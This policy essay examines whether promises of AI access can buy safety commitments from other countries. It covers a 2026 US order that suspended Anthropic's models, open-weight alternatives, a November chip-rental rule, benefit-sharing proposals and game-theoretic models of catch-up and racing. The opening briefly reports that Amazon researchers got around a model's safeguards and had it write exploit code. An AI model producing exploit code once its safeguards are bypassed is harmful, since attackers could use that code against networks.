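Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the order denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered.

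Information Age reported that Australia's agencies lost access to Mythos two weeks after getting it, and ENISA learned that it could no longer join Glasswing. But the order had not mentioned Mythos Preview, and Techzine found that some Glasswing members still had it, including the industrial security company Dragos. So it is unclear whether the order required Anthropic to exclude foreign agencies from the older model or whether the company was just being careful.

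American organisations got their access back first. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions it considered trustworthy, according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Glasswing's foreign members, however, were still waiting for Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls limited that model to approved US organisations, and Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government.

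### What a promise of access is worth

Australia lost access because one American company had reported a weakness in another's product. Australia had done nothing to cause the shutdown, and no safety measure it could have adopted would have prevented it.

Anthropic also wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and could not. A company can therefore keep a promise of access only if its government lets it, so any bargain that offers countries access in return must also bind the US government. Even a US government commitment might not last, because a later administration can reverse an executive decision. For this reason, the Atlantic Council wants Congress to legislate, though its main concern is American developers.

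In such a bargain, access is provided day by day and can stop in an evening, but some of the safety measures given in return are hard to undo. A country that turned away a data-centre project in return for access to Mythos would not get the project back when the access ended. Such a country would do better to ask for at least part of the return in a form it would keep after losing access, such as downloaded weights, trained engineers or its own computers.

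The June order also harmed the United States, because Americans lost access to the models too. This may have helped shorten the shutdown. But a developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could exclude only foreigners, and fewer Americans would then have a reason to object.

Companies sometimes reduce access for commercial reasons, and competition gives users some protection against this. A week after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use, but postponed the change after a backlash (Android Authority (2026), *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*). From 20 July it included the model in its more expensive plans, which the programmer Simon Willison credited to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps, to a lesser extent, the Chinese model Kimi 3 (Willison (2026), *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*).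 Competition between American companies protects users less against the US government, which can restrict several companies at once.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government could review advanced models for up to 30 days. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer. Yet on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

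Critics call the framework licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as "voluntary" in name only, and says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but kept it secret. The secrecy is a problem for other governments because it leaves unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with them, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that makes its tests useful to countries without a testing body. That had not happened by 1 December, when AISI published its tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards off.

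Reactions abroad mostly concerned dependence. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. The government replied that Britain should build technologies "that no one else can do without". This is more a bargaining strategy than a plan for self-sufficiency, since cutting Britain off would then harm whoever did it. The Netherlands can already try this with its lithography machines, but Barbados has nothing comparable to offer.

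### The open-weight alternative

A country can also guard against losing access by keeping downloaded models. Mary Mesaglio of the consultancy Gartner told Computer Weekly that organisations should, where possible, design their systems to work with any model. A hospital that can switch from Claude to an open model in a day would get worse answers during a shutdown, but its service would continue.

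The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed ones by roughly four to ten months, depending on the task. Countries that don't want to rely on China have two recent alternatives. In late October 2026, Paris-based Mistral published the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

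According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

The gap of 20 percentage points means that Ergo failed more than twice as often as Opus, but its lower price partly makes up for this. Two attempts with Ergo cost a fifth as much as one with Opus, and if attempts were independent, at least one of the two would succeed in about 88% of cases (1 − 0.35²). The real figure is lower because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Someone also has to recognise the correct answer, so cheap open models are most competitive where checking is easy, as with code that can be tested, and less competitive for medical advice.

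Having American, French and Chinese suppliers spreads the political risk. If a government has copies of all three models, no single country can take away the abilities it has today. Its access to future abilities is less secure, and in November 2026 the United States made future supply from China less certain.

### The November rule on remote chips

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand met much of this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

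A rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has restricted such rentals since 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

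The rule also covers chips that are already abroad, however long ago they arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it must ask BIS for authorisation, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Any data centres that countries built on the basis of that advice are now subject to the new rule.

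Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. They do not need one if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and they file monthly reports. An exporter can therefore supply an American company's data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but needs one to supply a Brazilian company's.

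When BIS judges licence applications, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. This is an existing example of offering countries access in return for policing chips, one of the responsibilities that non-frontier countries are asked to accept. However, the rule is meant to protect American national security, and it does not guarantee a licence to a country that cooperates.

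The effect on open-weight models is harder to predict. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses rented American chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new Moonshot model arrives six months behind the frontier, a user who relied on Moonshot alone would be 12 months behind just before the next release with a six-month cycle, and 18 months behind with a yearly one. The delay would give defenders elsewhere some extra time, because criminals use these models too.

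The delay could be much shorter, because BIS will decide applications case by case and Chinese developers may find other chips, including ones from domestic manufacturers. Enforcement has also been imperfect. Restricted Nvidia chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The rule also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

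### Does a country need the newest model?

Access to frontier AI matters less if older or smaller systems are good enough, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argued in November 2026 that they often are. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to document scientific agreement and disagreement without prescribing policy.

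In its second thematic brief, published just before the Bridgetown summit, the panel concluded that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrow models for particular tasks. The summary in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that narrow applications have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture.

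The panel also found that people can build language models that work well at modest cost by adapting an open model with rented computers and carefully chosen local data. It judged that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment, though they currently attract the least money. For example, a set of medical questions in Tigrinya, checked by native speakers, can help to adapt this year's model and test next year's, whoever makes them, and no foreign government can withdraw the questions.

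Some people in the industry disagree about how much frontier AI matters. Information Age reported that after the June shutdown Phil Laufenberg, chief AI officer at La Trobe University in Melbourne, predicted that a nation's productivity would depend on access to frontier models. The panel considers the effect of these models on productivity across whole economies still uncertain. That uncertainty is a reason not to give up too much for access, but it doesn't show that a country could go without access and lose nothing.

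The panel's suggestion that countries taking these other routes can avoid many AI risks is less convincing. They can avoid some risks from their own use of frontier models, but attackers abroad will use those models anyway.

The case for having the newest model is clearest in cyber defence. A program that searches a hospital's network for flaws has to find them before an attacker's program does, so it loses value whenever attackers get something better. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and results on AISI's hardest test network showed that a single generation of models can make a large difference. By contrast, a program that recognises diseased maize in 2026 will be just as useful to a farmer in 2028, even if better ones exist by then.

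Countries can benefit from frontier models without using them. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows and then fixes it, every ministry that installs the update is safer. This doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as a tax system that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago. Glasswing's American members have no particular reason to examine that software, so somebody in that country needs a strong model to do it.

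Security checks and safety testing both need the newest systems, but only a small group of users has to have access to them. A national incident response team or a regional testing institute could ask for access to the latest closed models, while clinics, schools and farm advisers used open or narrow ones. An order like the one in June would interrupt the security checks and testing, but the clinics could keep working.

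## Can an offer of access persuade countries to adopt safety measures?

The access argument relies on governments being willing to accept conditions in return for AI they want, such as the newest models for an incident response team. A frontier country, or a coalition that includes one, offers access to AI and names the safety measures it wants in return. Someone checks whether the recipient carries out the measures, and the supplier withholds access if the recipient does not.

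An offer of access in exchange for safety measures can fail at each step. A country has no reason to accept conditions if companies would sell it the same access anyway, and it can ignore the conditions if nobody checks. The supplier may be unwilling to cut off a good customer, or may cut off a country that did everything it promised.

### What frontier countries could share

Such offers are usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists three things to share: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money.

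The resources needed to develop AI include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool computers, as European states pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or pay for developers in poor countries to use cloud services. These resources depend on one another, since chips are of little use to a country without engineers to run them.

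Access to finished systems can mean subsidised subscriptions, lower prices in poor countries or support for open-weight models. Price is a barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

Money is more flexible, because a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more, such as clinics. It could come from taxes on AI profits or directly from companies. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, developers would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. But the record of foreign aid gives little reason to expect generosity. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

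According to Dennis and colleagues, people support benefit sharing for three reasons. Some want economic growth in poorer countries, some want those countries to control their own technology, and some want to advance a leading state's interests or win support for international rules. Safety conditions fit only the last motive well. A donor who wants to reduce poverty has little reason to cut off a clinic's diagnostic software because the government failed to inspect a data centre. Conditions of any kind also reduce a country's control over its technology, which is what the second group wants to increase.

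Some offers would share power with the recipient, such as a frontier model's weights or a veto over how the supplier uses its next system. Subsidised subscriptions or a development grant would share only benefits, because they leave the supplier about as dominant as before. The boundary is unclear, since a very large and permanent payment also makes the recipient stronger.

A small state might file incident reports in return for subsidies. But a country that gave up a serious AI programme would probably want some power in return, because it could otherwise do little to hold the leading AI country to the deal. Paying countries to give up such programmes could even tempt others to start them so that they have something to trade.

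Dennis and colleagues expect five difficulties. Markets may spread AI's benefits without help. The governments and companies that would have to pay may refuse. Wider access may put dangerous systems in more hands. Strategic rivalry may limit what leading states will share, and a powerful state may use sharing to coerce recipients.

The most immediate problem with trading access for safety measures is that companies already offered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to people in most countries by January 2025. A government would therefore have to offer more than ordinary access, such as lower prices, a guaranteed supply of chips or early use of a model that the public can't buy.

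### Four proposed bargains

Several researchers have designed bargains that tie access to safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would obtain advanced models and distribute them, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies, and takes President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech as its model.

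Another plan draws on nuclear control, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects facilities and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI equivalent of the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement to support it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) combines sharing money, technology and skills with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

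The table compares their terms. For Chips for Peace and the framework, the last column gives what the terms imply.

| Proposal | What a country gets | What it must do | If it breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative | Safe advanced models at fair prices, with training and infrastructure | Join a governance regime, for example by tightening regulation or limiting military AI | No set procedure |
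| O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | A share of benefits to make up for the burden of regulation | Regulate AI at home and help stop dangerous capabilities from spreading | Exclusion, since members would not pass high-risk models to outsiders |
| Belfield: Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to import large numbers of the most advanced chips | Apply certified safeguards and keep track of its chips | Chip imports stop until it complies again |
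| Adan and colleagues: benefit-sharing framework | Money, technology and training | Meet safety conditions and help stop dangerous capabilities from spreading | Loss of its claim to access, which depends on safety |

Belfield's proposal has the most direct penalty. The agency he proposes would set safeguards and check that countries apply them. The countries that dominate the chip supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would refuse to send large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

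Belfield expects the threat to withhold chips to work because advanced chips go out of date in a few years or even months, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. The threat is strong against the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which import many chips and, Belfield notes, might resent the limits. It has little force against Rwanda, which does not buy chips on that scale. It would also weaken if developers learned to train the best models with much less computing power, or on machines spread over many sites. Belfield accepts that his proposals would then be much less attractive.

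The agreement would also take a long time to build. Governments would first set up a register of chips, then audit chip movements, then require security features inside the chips. They would refuse chips to countries without AI safeguards only in the fourth and last phase.

The Collaborative would suit poor importers better. It could also let experts in many countries use advanced models early, to study new threats and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. But Ho and colleagues suggest only "more speculatively" that membership could be an incentive. To prevent misuse, they want the Collaborative to have a clear mandate, members who understand the models' risks, and controls on how models are distributed and secured. They say it may also be necessary to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. Expelling a poor member later would conflict with the Collaborative's other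 purpose, since the people who lost medical or farming tools would rarely be the ones who broke the rules.

Some conditions for access are easier to verify than others. An inspector can easily find out whether a country has an incident response team, but it is much harder to show that no data centre there is training a dangerous model. Belfield describes one method, in which an inspector sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with undeclared training, and the inspector learns nothing else about its work.

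### When joining is worth the cost

Whatever the design, a country gains by joining if

q(A − B) > C + L

Here A is the yearly value of the promised access, B is the value of the best alternative, and q is the probability that the supplier delivers. C is the cost of the safety measures beyond what the country would spend on them for its own benefit. L is the value the country puts on the autonomy it gives up, such as the freedom to buy from another supplier. Only the difference between A and B counts, because a country that refuses the deal still has the alternative.

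The table shows the positions of two hypothetical countries before and after a good open-weight model becomes available. One is a middle power that values the package at $10 billion a year and thinks it has a 70% chance of getting it. The other is a poor importer that values its package at $100 million and, having less influence over the supplier, puts the chance at 50%.

| Hypothetical country | Best alternative (B) | Expected extra value, q(A − B) | Costs (C + L) | Net gain from joining |
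|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power, no open-weight model | $4 billion | $4.2 billion | $3 billion | +$1.2 billion |
| Middle power, open-weight model | $7.5 billion | $1.75 billion | $3 billion | −$1.25 billion |
| Poor importer, no open-weight model | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million | +$20 million |
| Poor importer, open-weight model | $70 million | $15 million | $20 million | −$5 million |

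Both countries would join only if they had no good open model to download. In practice, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so many countries probably have access to one that is good enough for everyday uses.

The supplier could still persuade the importer to join, because the importer needs computers and trained staff to get much out of an open model. If the supplier adds computers and training that raise the value of the package to $180 million, joining brings a net gain of $35 million even with the open model available. The importer would also accept the original package if the chance of the supplier delivering it were above two-thirds.

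A more reliable promise would not persuade the middle power, because even if delivery were certain, it would gain only $2.5 billion of extra value for $3 billion of costs. It already has engineers and data centres, so the supplier would have to offer something it could not get by downloading a model, such as early use of the newest models for cyber defence or a say in how the supplier governs them.

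A supplier could also gain members by making the alternatives to joining worse. Suppose it restricts open-weight models, and the middle power's alternative falls from $7.5 billion back to $4 billion. The country now joins, because joining is worth $5.2 billion after costs, but it is $2.3 billion a year worse off than before the restriction. Dennis and colleagues warn of this tactic, in which a state blocks technology that markets would have spread and then offers relief in return for concessions.

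The formula leaves out the damage from a broken promise. A country that reorganises its public services around promised access may end up worse off than if it had never joined. If losing access would cost the middle power $2 billion, the 30% chance of that loss reduces its expected gain by $600 million, half the gain in the table's first row.

Measures that benefit the country adopting them, such as repairing networks, need no offer of access, because C is close to zero. But limits on hosting can be expensive. In the earlier invented example, a country lost $900 million by turning away a data-centre project. With a 70% chance that access is delivered, it would have to be worth almost $1.3 billion more than the alternative to make up for that loss, before counting any loss of autonomy.

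### Whether recipients can believe the promise

Those sums depend heavily on q, the chance of delivery. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the credibility of a much more dramatic promise, an American commitment not to threaten rivals' survival even if powerful AI made that easy. The paper is not about chips or subscriptions for importing countries, but two of the problems it identifies also affect promises of access.

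The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to make a government keep its promises today may be trivial once AI has made that government far richer and stronger. The United States now needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and foreign customers, so it has a reason to keep its promises to the countries that provide them. If AI later helped American companies replace those suppliers, the United States would have less reason to do so.

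The "type shift" problem is that a government's intentions can change when its officials change their minds or are replaced, which takes only an ordinary election. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. By May the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, was advising the Trump administration on a replacement for the rule. The withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 was even faster and happened without a change of government.

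A government's promise is more believable if the government would lose something by breaking it. Making the promise publicly puts its reputation at risk. Patell and Guest doubt that this would restrain a country with overwhelming power, but it should work better for promises of access, because companies and governments that want to sell AI abroad need customers to trust them. Spending money at the outset is weaker evidence that a government will keep its promise, because an untrustworthy government would also spend it if it expected to gain enough by breaking its word later.

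Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a deposit that a government loses if it breaks an agreement. For example, the United States could place many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke the agreement. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and one that is politically possible now might look tiny to a country with powerful AI.

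Gulf states and Malaysia already hold something like this deposit, since they host many foreign companies' chips, but poor importers without large data centres do not. The deposit would lose much of its value if the chips had a control Belfield describes, which slows or stops a chip unless it keeps receiving a signed approval. This would strengthen the supplier's threat to punish a host that breached the agreement, but it would leave the host less protected if the supplier broke its promise.

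The same conflict affects most kinds of access. A supplier can close an online account but can't take back an engineer's training, so the benefits a recipient can rely on most give the supplier the least power to enforce its conditions.

Providing access in small instalments would reduce the problem for both sides. For example, the supplier might train fifty engineers and deliver some computers each year after an inspection of that year's safety work. If either side stopped, the other would lose about a year's effort.

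*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some sharing deals are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most advanced AI, because the winner would no longer have a reason to sign. In its example, the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they win the race. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, because the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing.

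Barbados has no chance of winning such a race, so it can't offer a share of its own possible gains in return for a share of the winner's. But the argument about timing still applies to importing countries, because their chips, markets and diplomatic support are probably worth most to the leaders while they are competing. Signing early doesn't solve the power shift problem, since the winner would still have to honour the deal after it no longer needed those countries.

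### What governments have offered so far

Governments have made several prominent offers to spread AI, but the main ones do not require recipients to adopt safety measures in return. The Delhi declaration of February 2026 includes a voluntary charter for spreading basic AI resources, which does not require suppliers to provide anything or recipients to do anything to qualify.

The United States has mostly offered access in order to win markets and allies. Dennis and colleagues cite the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which pledged $100 million in 2024 for training and wider access in developing countries. The US export credit agency also approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help poorer countries buy American AI.

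In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a more ambitious export programme. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, which federal agencies can help finance. The packages must comply with US export controls, but the order does not require a buyer's government to test models or report incidents. Its main purpose is to spread American technology and reduce reliance on rivals' technology.

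American think tanks have suggested harder bargaining, though mainly over security and rivalry with China. The Carnegie Endowment wanted the US government to use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states" and to do more to stop chip smuggling to China. CNAS (2025) supported secure data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop those countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. It also recommended giving partners useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing of their own. Partners might get better services but become more dependent on the United States.

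The US chip rule of November 2026 comes closer to a conditional offer, because a country's record on export controls counts in licensing decisions. But a country could have a perfect export-control record without testing any AI models.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 names "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles. According to Dennis and colleagues, these benefits include support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries and access to AI products and services. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Neither proposal set out safety measures that a country must adopt to get help.

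*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares this competition to the use of foreign aid to gain influence. The competition makes safety conditions harder to introduce. If Washington offered Kenya computers in return for burdensome inspections and Beijing offered them without inspections, Kenya would have less reason to accept the American offer. The conditions would be much more effective if both suppliers imposed them, but they would first have to agree on what to require.

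### Danger and coercion

Benefit sharing can also make the world less safe. Even if a country adopts every measure in an agreement, criminals there may misuse the shared model, thieves may copy it, or a company may use shared chips to build a dangerous system. Dennis and colleagues accept that the harm could outweigh the benefits and note that some formal models predict more racing when a competitor that is behind receives technology.

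The problem is worst for systems that can protect the world against dangerous AI. Ho and colleagues point out that these are likely to be highly capable general-purpose models, which could do exceptional harm if misused. The Collaborative would have to share them widely enough to be useful while stopping anyone from copying their weights.

Most remedies leave the supplier in control of the technology. A developer can offer a model over the internet instead of handing over the weights. Cloud companies can check what kind of work a customer is running. Future chips might enforce limits themselves, although Dennis and colleagues think this needs much more research.

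Suppliers could also start with low-risk help, such as internet connections and narrow programs for health or farming. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so this could do a lot of good even without frontier models.

But a supplier that can stop misuse can often also stop legitimate use. If a country's hospitals and tax office depend on a monitored foreign model, its government may have to consider the supplier's wishes on trade or a UN vote. Dennis and colleagues recommend that recipients help design the schemes and that suppliers give credible assurances. These steps could make the terms fairer, but the supplier would still be able to turn the system off.

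Wiaterek and Snoeij expect benefit sharing, if it continues as it is, to strengthen American and Chinese dominance, and they look instead to countries with their own bargaining power. India is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important source of growth for Google, so it might be able to demand both frontier models and the means to build advanced systems at home. Smaller countries could seek similar influence by negotiating as a region. Such influence could protect their access better than a promise, because a supplier that cut them off would lose their business. However, a country that can insist on access can also refuse the safety conditions attached to it.

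Countries without such a large market would need written limits on the supplier's power to suspend access. An agreement could list the breaches that justify suspension, require notice before access ends and have an independent body decide whether a breach has occurred. The supplier could not then cut off a hospital's software over a tariff dispute. Belfield's agency could make such decisions about chips, though the chip-producing countries would still have to accept a finding that a country they disliked was complying.

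Some sharing needs less enforcement because the supplier benefits too. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. Sharing defensive software also benefits the supplier, since attackers can use a poorly protected network in one country to reach targets in another.

If a supplier would hurt itself by stopping its help, the recipient can trust that help more than most. For the same reason, a threat to withhold it is weak, and frontier countries would do better to provide it without conditions.

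## Does the hope of catching up favour restraint or racing?

A country that accepts an offer of access remains a customer, but some governments want to build advanced AI themselves, or at least avoid falling further behind. The catch-up argument links that ambition to safety. It has two versions, which differ on which countries should stop.

In the pause version, a country that is behind should support a halt because everyone else would have time to close the gap if the United States and China stopped work on their most powerful systems. In the sharing version, the country that is behind gives up the most dangerous research, and in return the leader shares its other discoveries. The country can then make progress in medicine or industry, for example, while leaving the last and most powerful step in AI development to the leader.

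Game theorists have studied both kinds of restraint. They call the player that is behind the "laggard", with no judgement implied.

### Discoveries in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) works out when the sharing version could hold between two states that don't trust each other. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar exchange. The paper is a preliminary draft, and GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* lists no later version, so the reasoning deserves more weight than the exact numbers.

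In the model, two states each have a stock of basic AI knowledge, measured in discoveries, and one starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν. With probability φ it also causes a failure, such as an accident or a financial crash, which lowers both states' payoffs by λ. At the end of the period, the leader can give the laggard some of its knowledge, which carries no new risk of failure because the leader has already tested it.

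A discovery that only the leader has is worth α per period to the leader and nothing to the laggard. If the leader shares it, each state receives α/2 per period, so sharing halves the leader's income from that discovery.

Eventually one discovery turns out to be "transformative AI", but nobody knows in advance which one. Each time the most advanced state adds to its stock of discoveries, there is a probability θ that the new discovery is transformative AI. The first state to reach it receives τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.

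Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the laggard starts researching or the leader stops sharing, the bargain ends for good and they go back to competing. While it lasts, the laggard saves the cost of research, the leader is certain to finish first, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

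Whether both states would accept depends on how far apart they are. Stafford and Trager give an example with a discovery rate of 40% per period, a 10% chance that any new discovery is the breakthrough, and a large penalty for coming second (κ = 4). The table adds the laggard's chance of winning a race, which follows from those two probabilities if both states keep researching until one wins.

| Laggard's starting position | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Would the laggard accept the deal? | Would the leader? |
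|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery behind | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries behind | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries behind | 17% | Yes | No |
| 10 discoveries behind | 1% | Yes | No |

In this example, a deal for the laggard's restraint works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A closer laggard prefers to gamble on winning, and the leader does not fear a more distant one enough to offer anything in return for its restraint. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. With other parameter values, a deal can work across a wider range of gaps.

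Both sides accept the deal only if the stakes are high. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, then whatever the distance between them, the laggard would accept but the leader would refuse because it has too little to lose in a race.

The outcome also depends on how large the benefits of ordinary discoveries are. If they are small, a state that is far behind gives up research without being offered anything. If they are larger and failures do serious harm, the leader may share even with a state that is far behind, just to stop it from causing accidents. If they are very large, both states race however large the gap between them.

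#### Why cash can fail where sharing works

A leader could also keep its discoveries to itself and pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the gap would then widen with every discovery, and the leader would need the deal less each time. In many cases, the laggard would drop out even without payment once the gap was large enough, so the leader would stop paying at that point. A laggard that foresees this will start racing just before then, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so neither has a reason to sign at the start. A single large payment fails as well, because the laggard can take the money and carry on researching.

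Sharing discoveries avoids the problem by keeping the gap between leader and laggard constant. The laggard can always return to racing with the same prospects as before, so the leader always has a reason to keep its side of the agreement. This gives the laggard some protection against the broken promises that weaken offers of access.

Sharing has the greatest advantage over cash payments when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. When discoveries are slower, payments can last long enough to satisfy both sides, and for some parameter values only payments work.

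Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could also compensate a laggard by letting it use the leader's technology over the internet without learning how it works. Such access probably has the same weakness as cash, since a government learns little about building a model from a subscription to Claude. If a laggard gave up its own research for cheap subscriptions, its threat to resume the race would become a little weaker each year.

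#### Cheating and measurement

The bargain can hold despite some secrecy. In one extension of the model, the laggard can research in secret, and the leader finds out only if the laggard causes a failure or openly uses what it has learned. For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share from the beginning. But when the breakthrough is many periods away or failures are damaging, the laggard does better by accepting the leader's free discoveries than by paying for secret research.

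In another extension, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has made a new one. This arrangement can also hold, but bad luck may end it. If the leader discovers nothing for a long time, it runs out of discoveries to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that knowledge can't be handed over in measured amounts because it consists of evidence together with a framework for interpreting it. A ministry that received a leader's training code but had no experienced engineers might learn very little. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure knowledge but suggest, as a practical rule, that the leader hand over all its research up to a certain date.

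That rule would be easier to check, but it shows how uncomfortable the bargain could be for the leader. In the model, ordinary discoveries are also steps towards transformative AI, so each one the leader shares keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race. This makes the deal credible, but it also keeps a second dangerous programme possible.

### Why a laggard may race while the leader pauses

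The pause version involves no transfer of knowledge, so it depends on whether each side prefers to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every economically important field.

Each state either races or pauses. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is ruinous for both states. A pausing state takes full precautions, which remove this risk but slow it down. Because a pausing state can still win, a pause in the equations is closer to slow, careful development than to a stop. The 15% is a judgement, based partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

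Four quantities determine what the states do:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's advantage in computing, research and wealth.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W.
- **The cost of lost control (C)** is measured against the value of a safe win, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
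- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** measures how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead in capability is less likely to decide the outcome.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

If only one races, its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^(0.15/σ).

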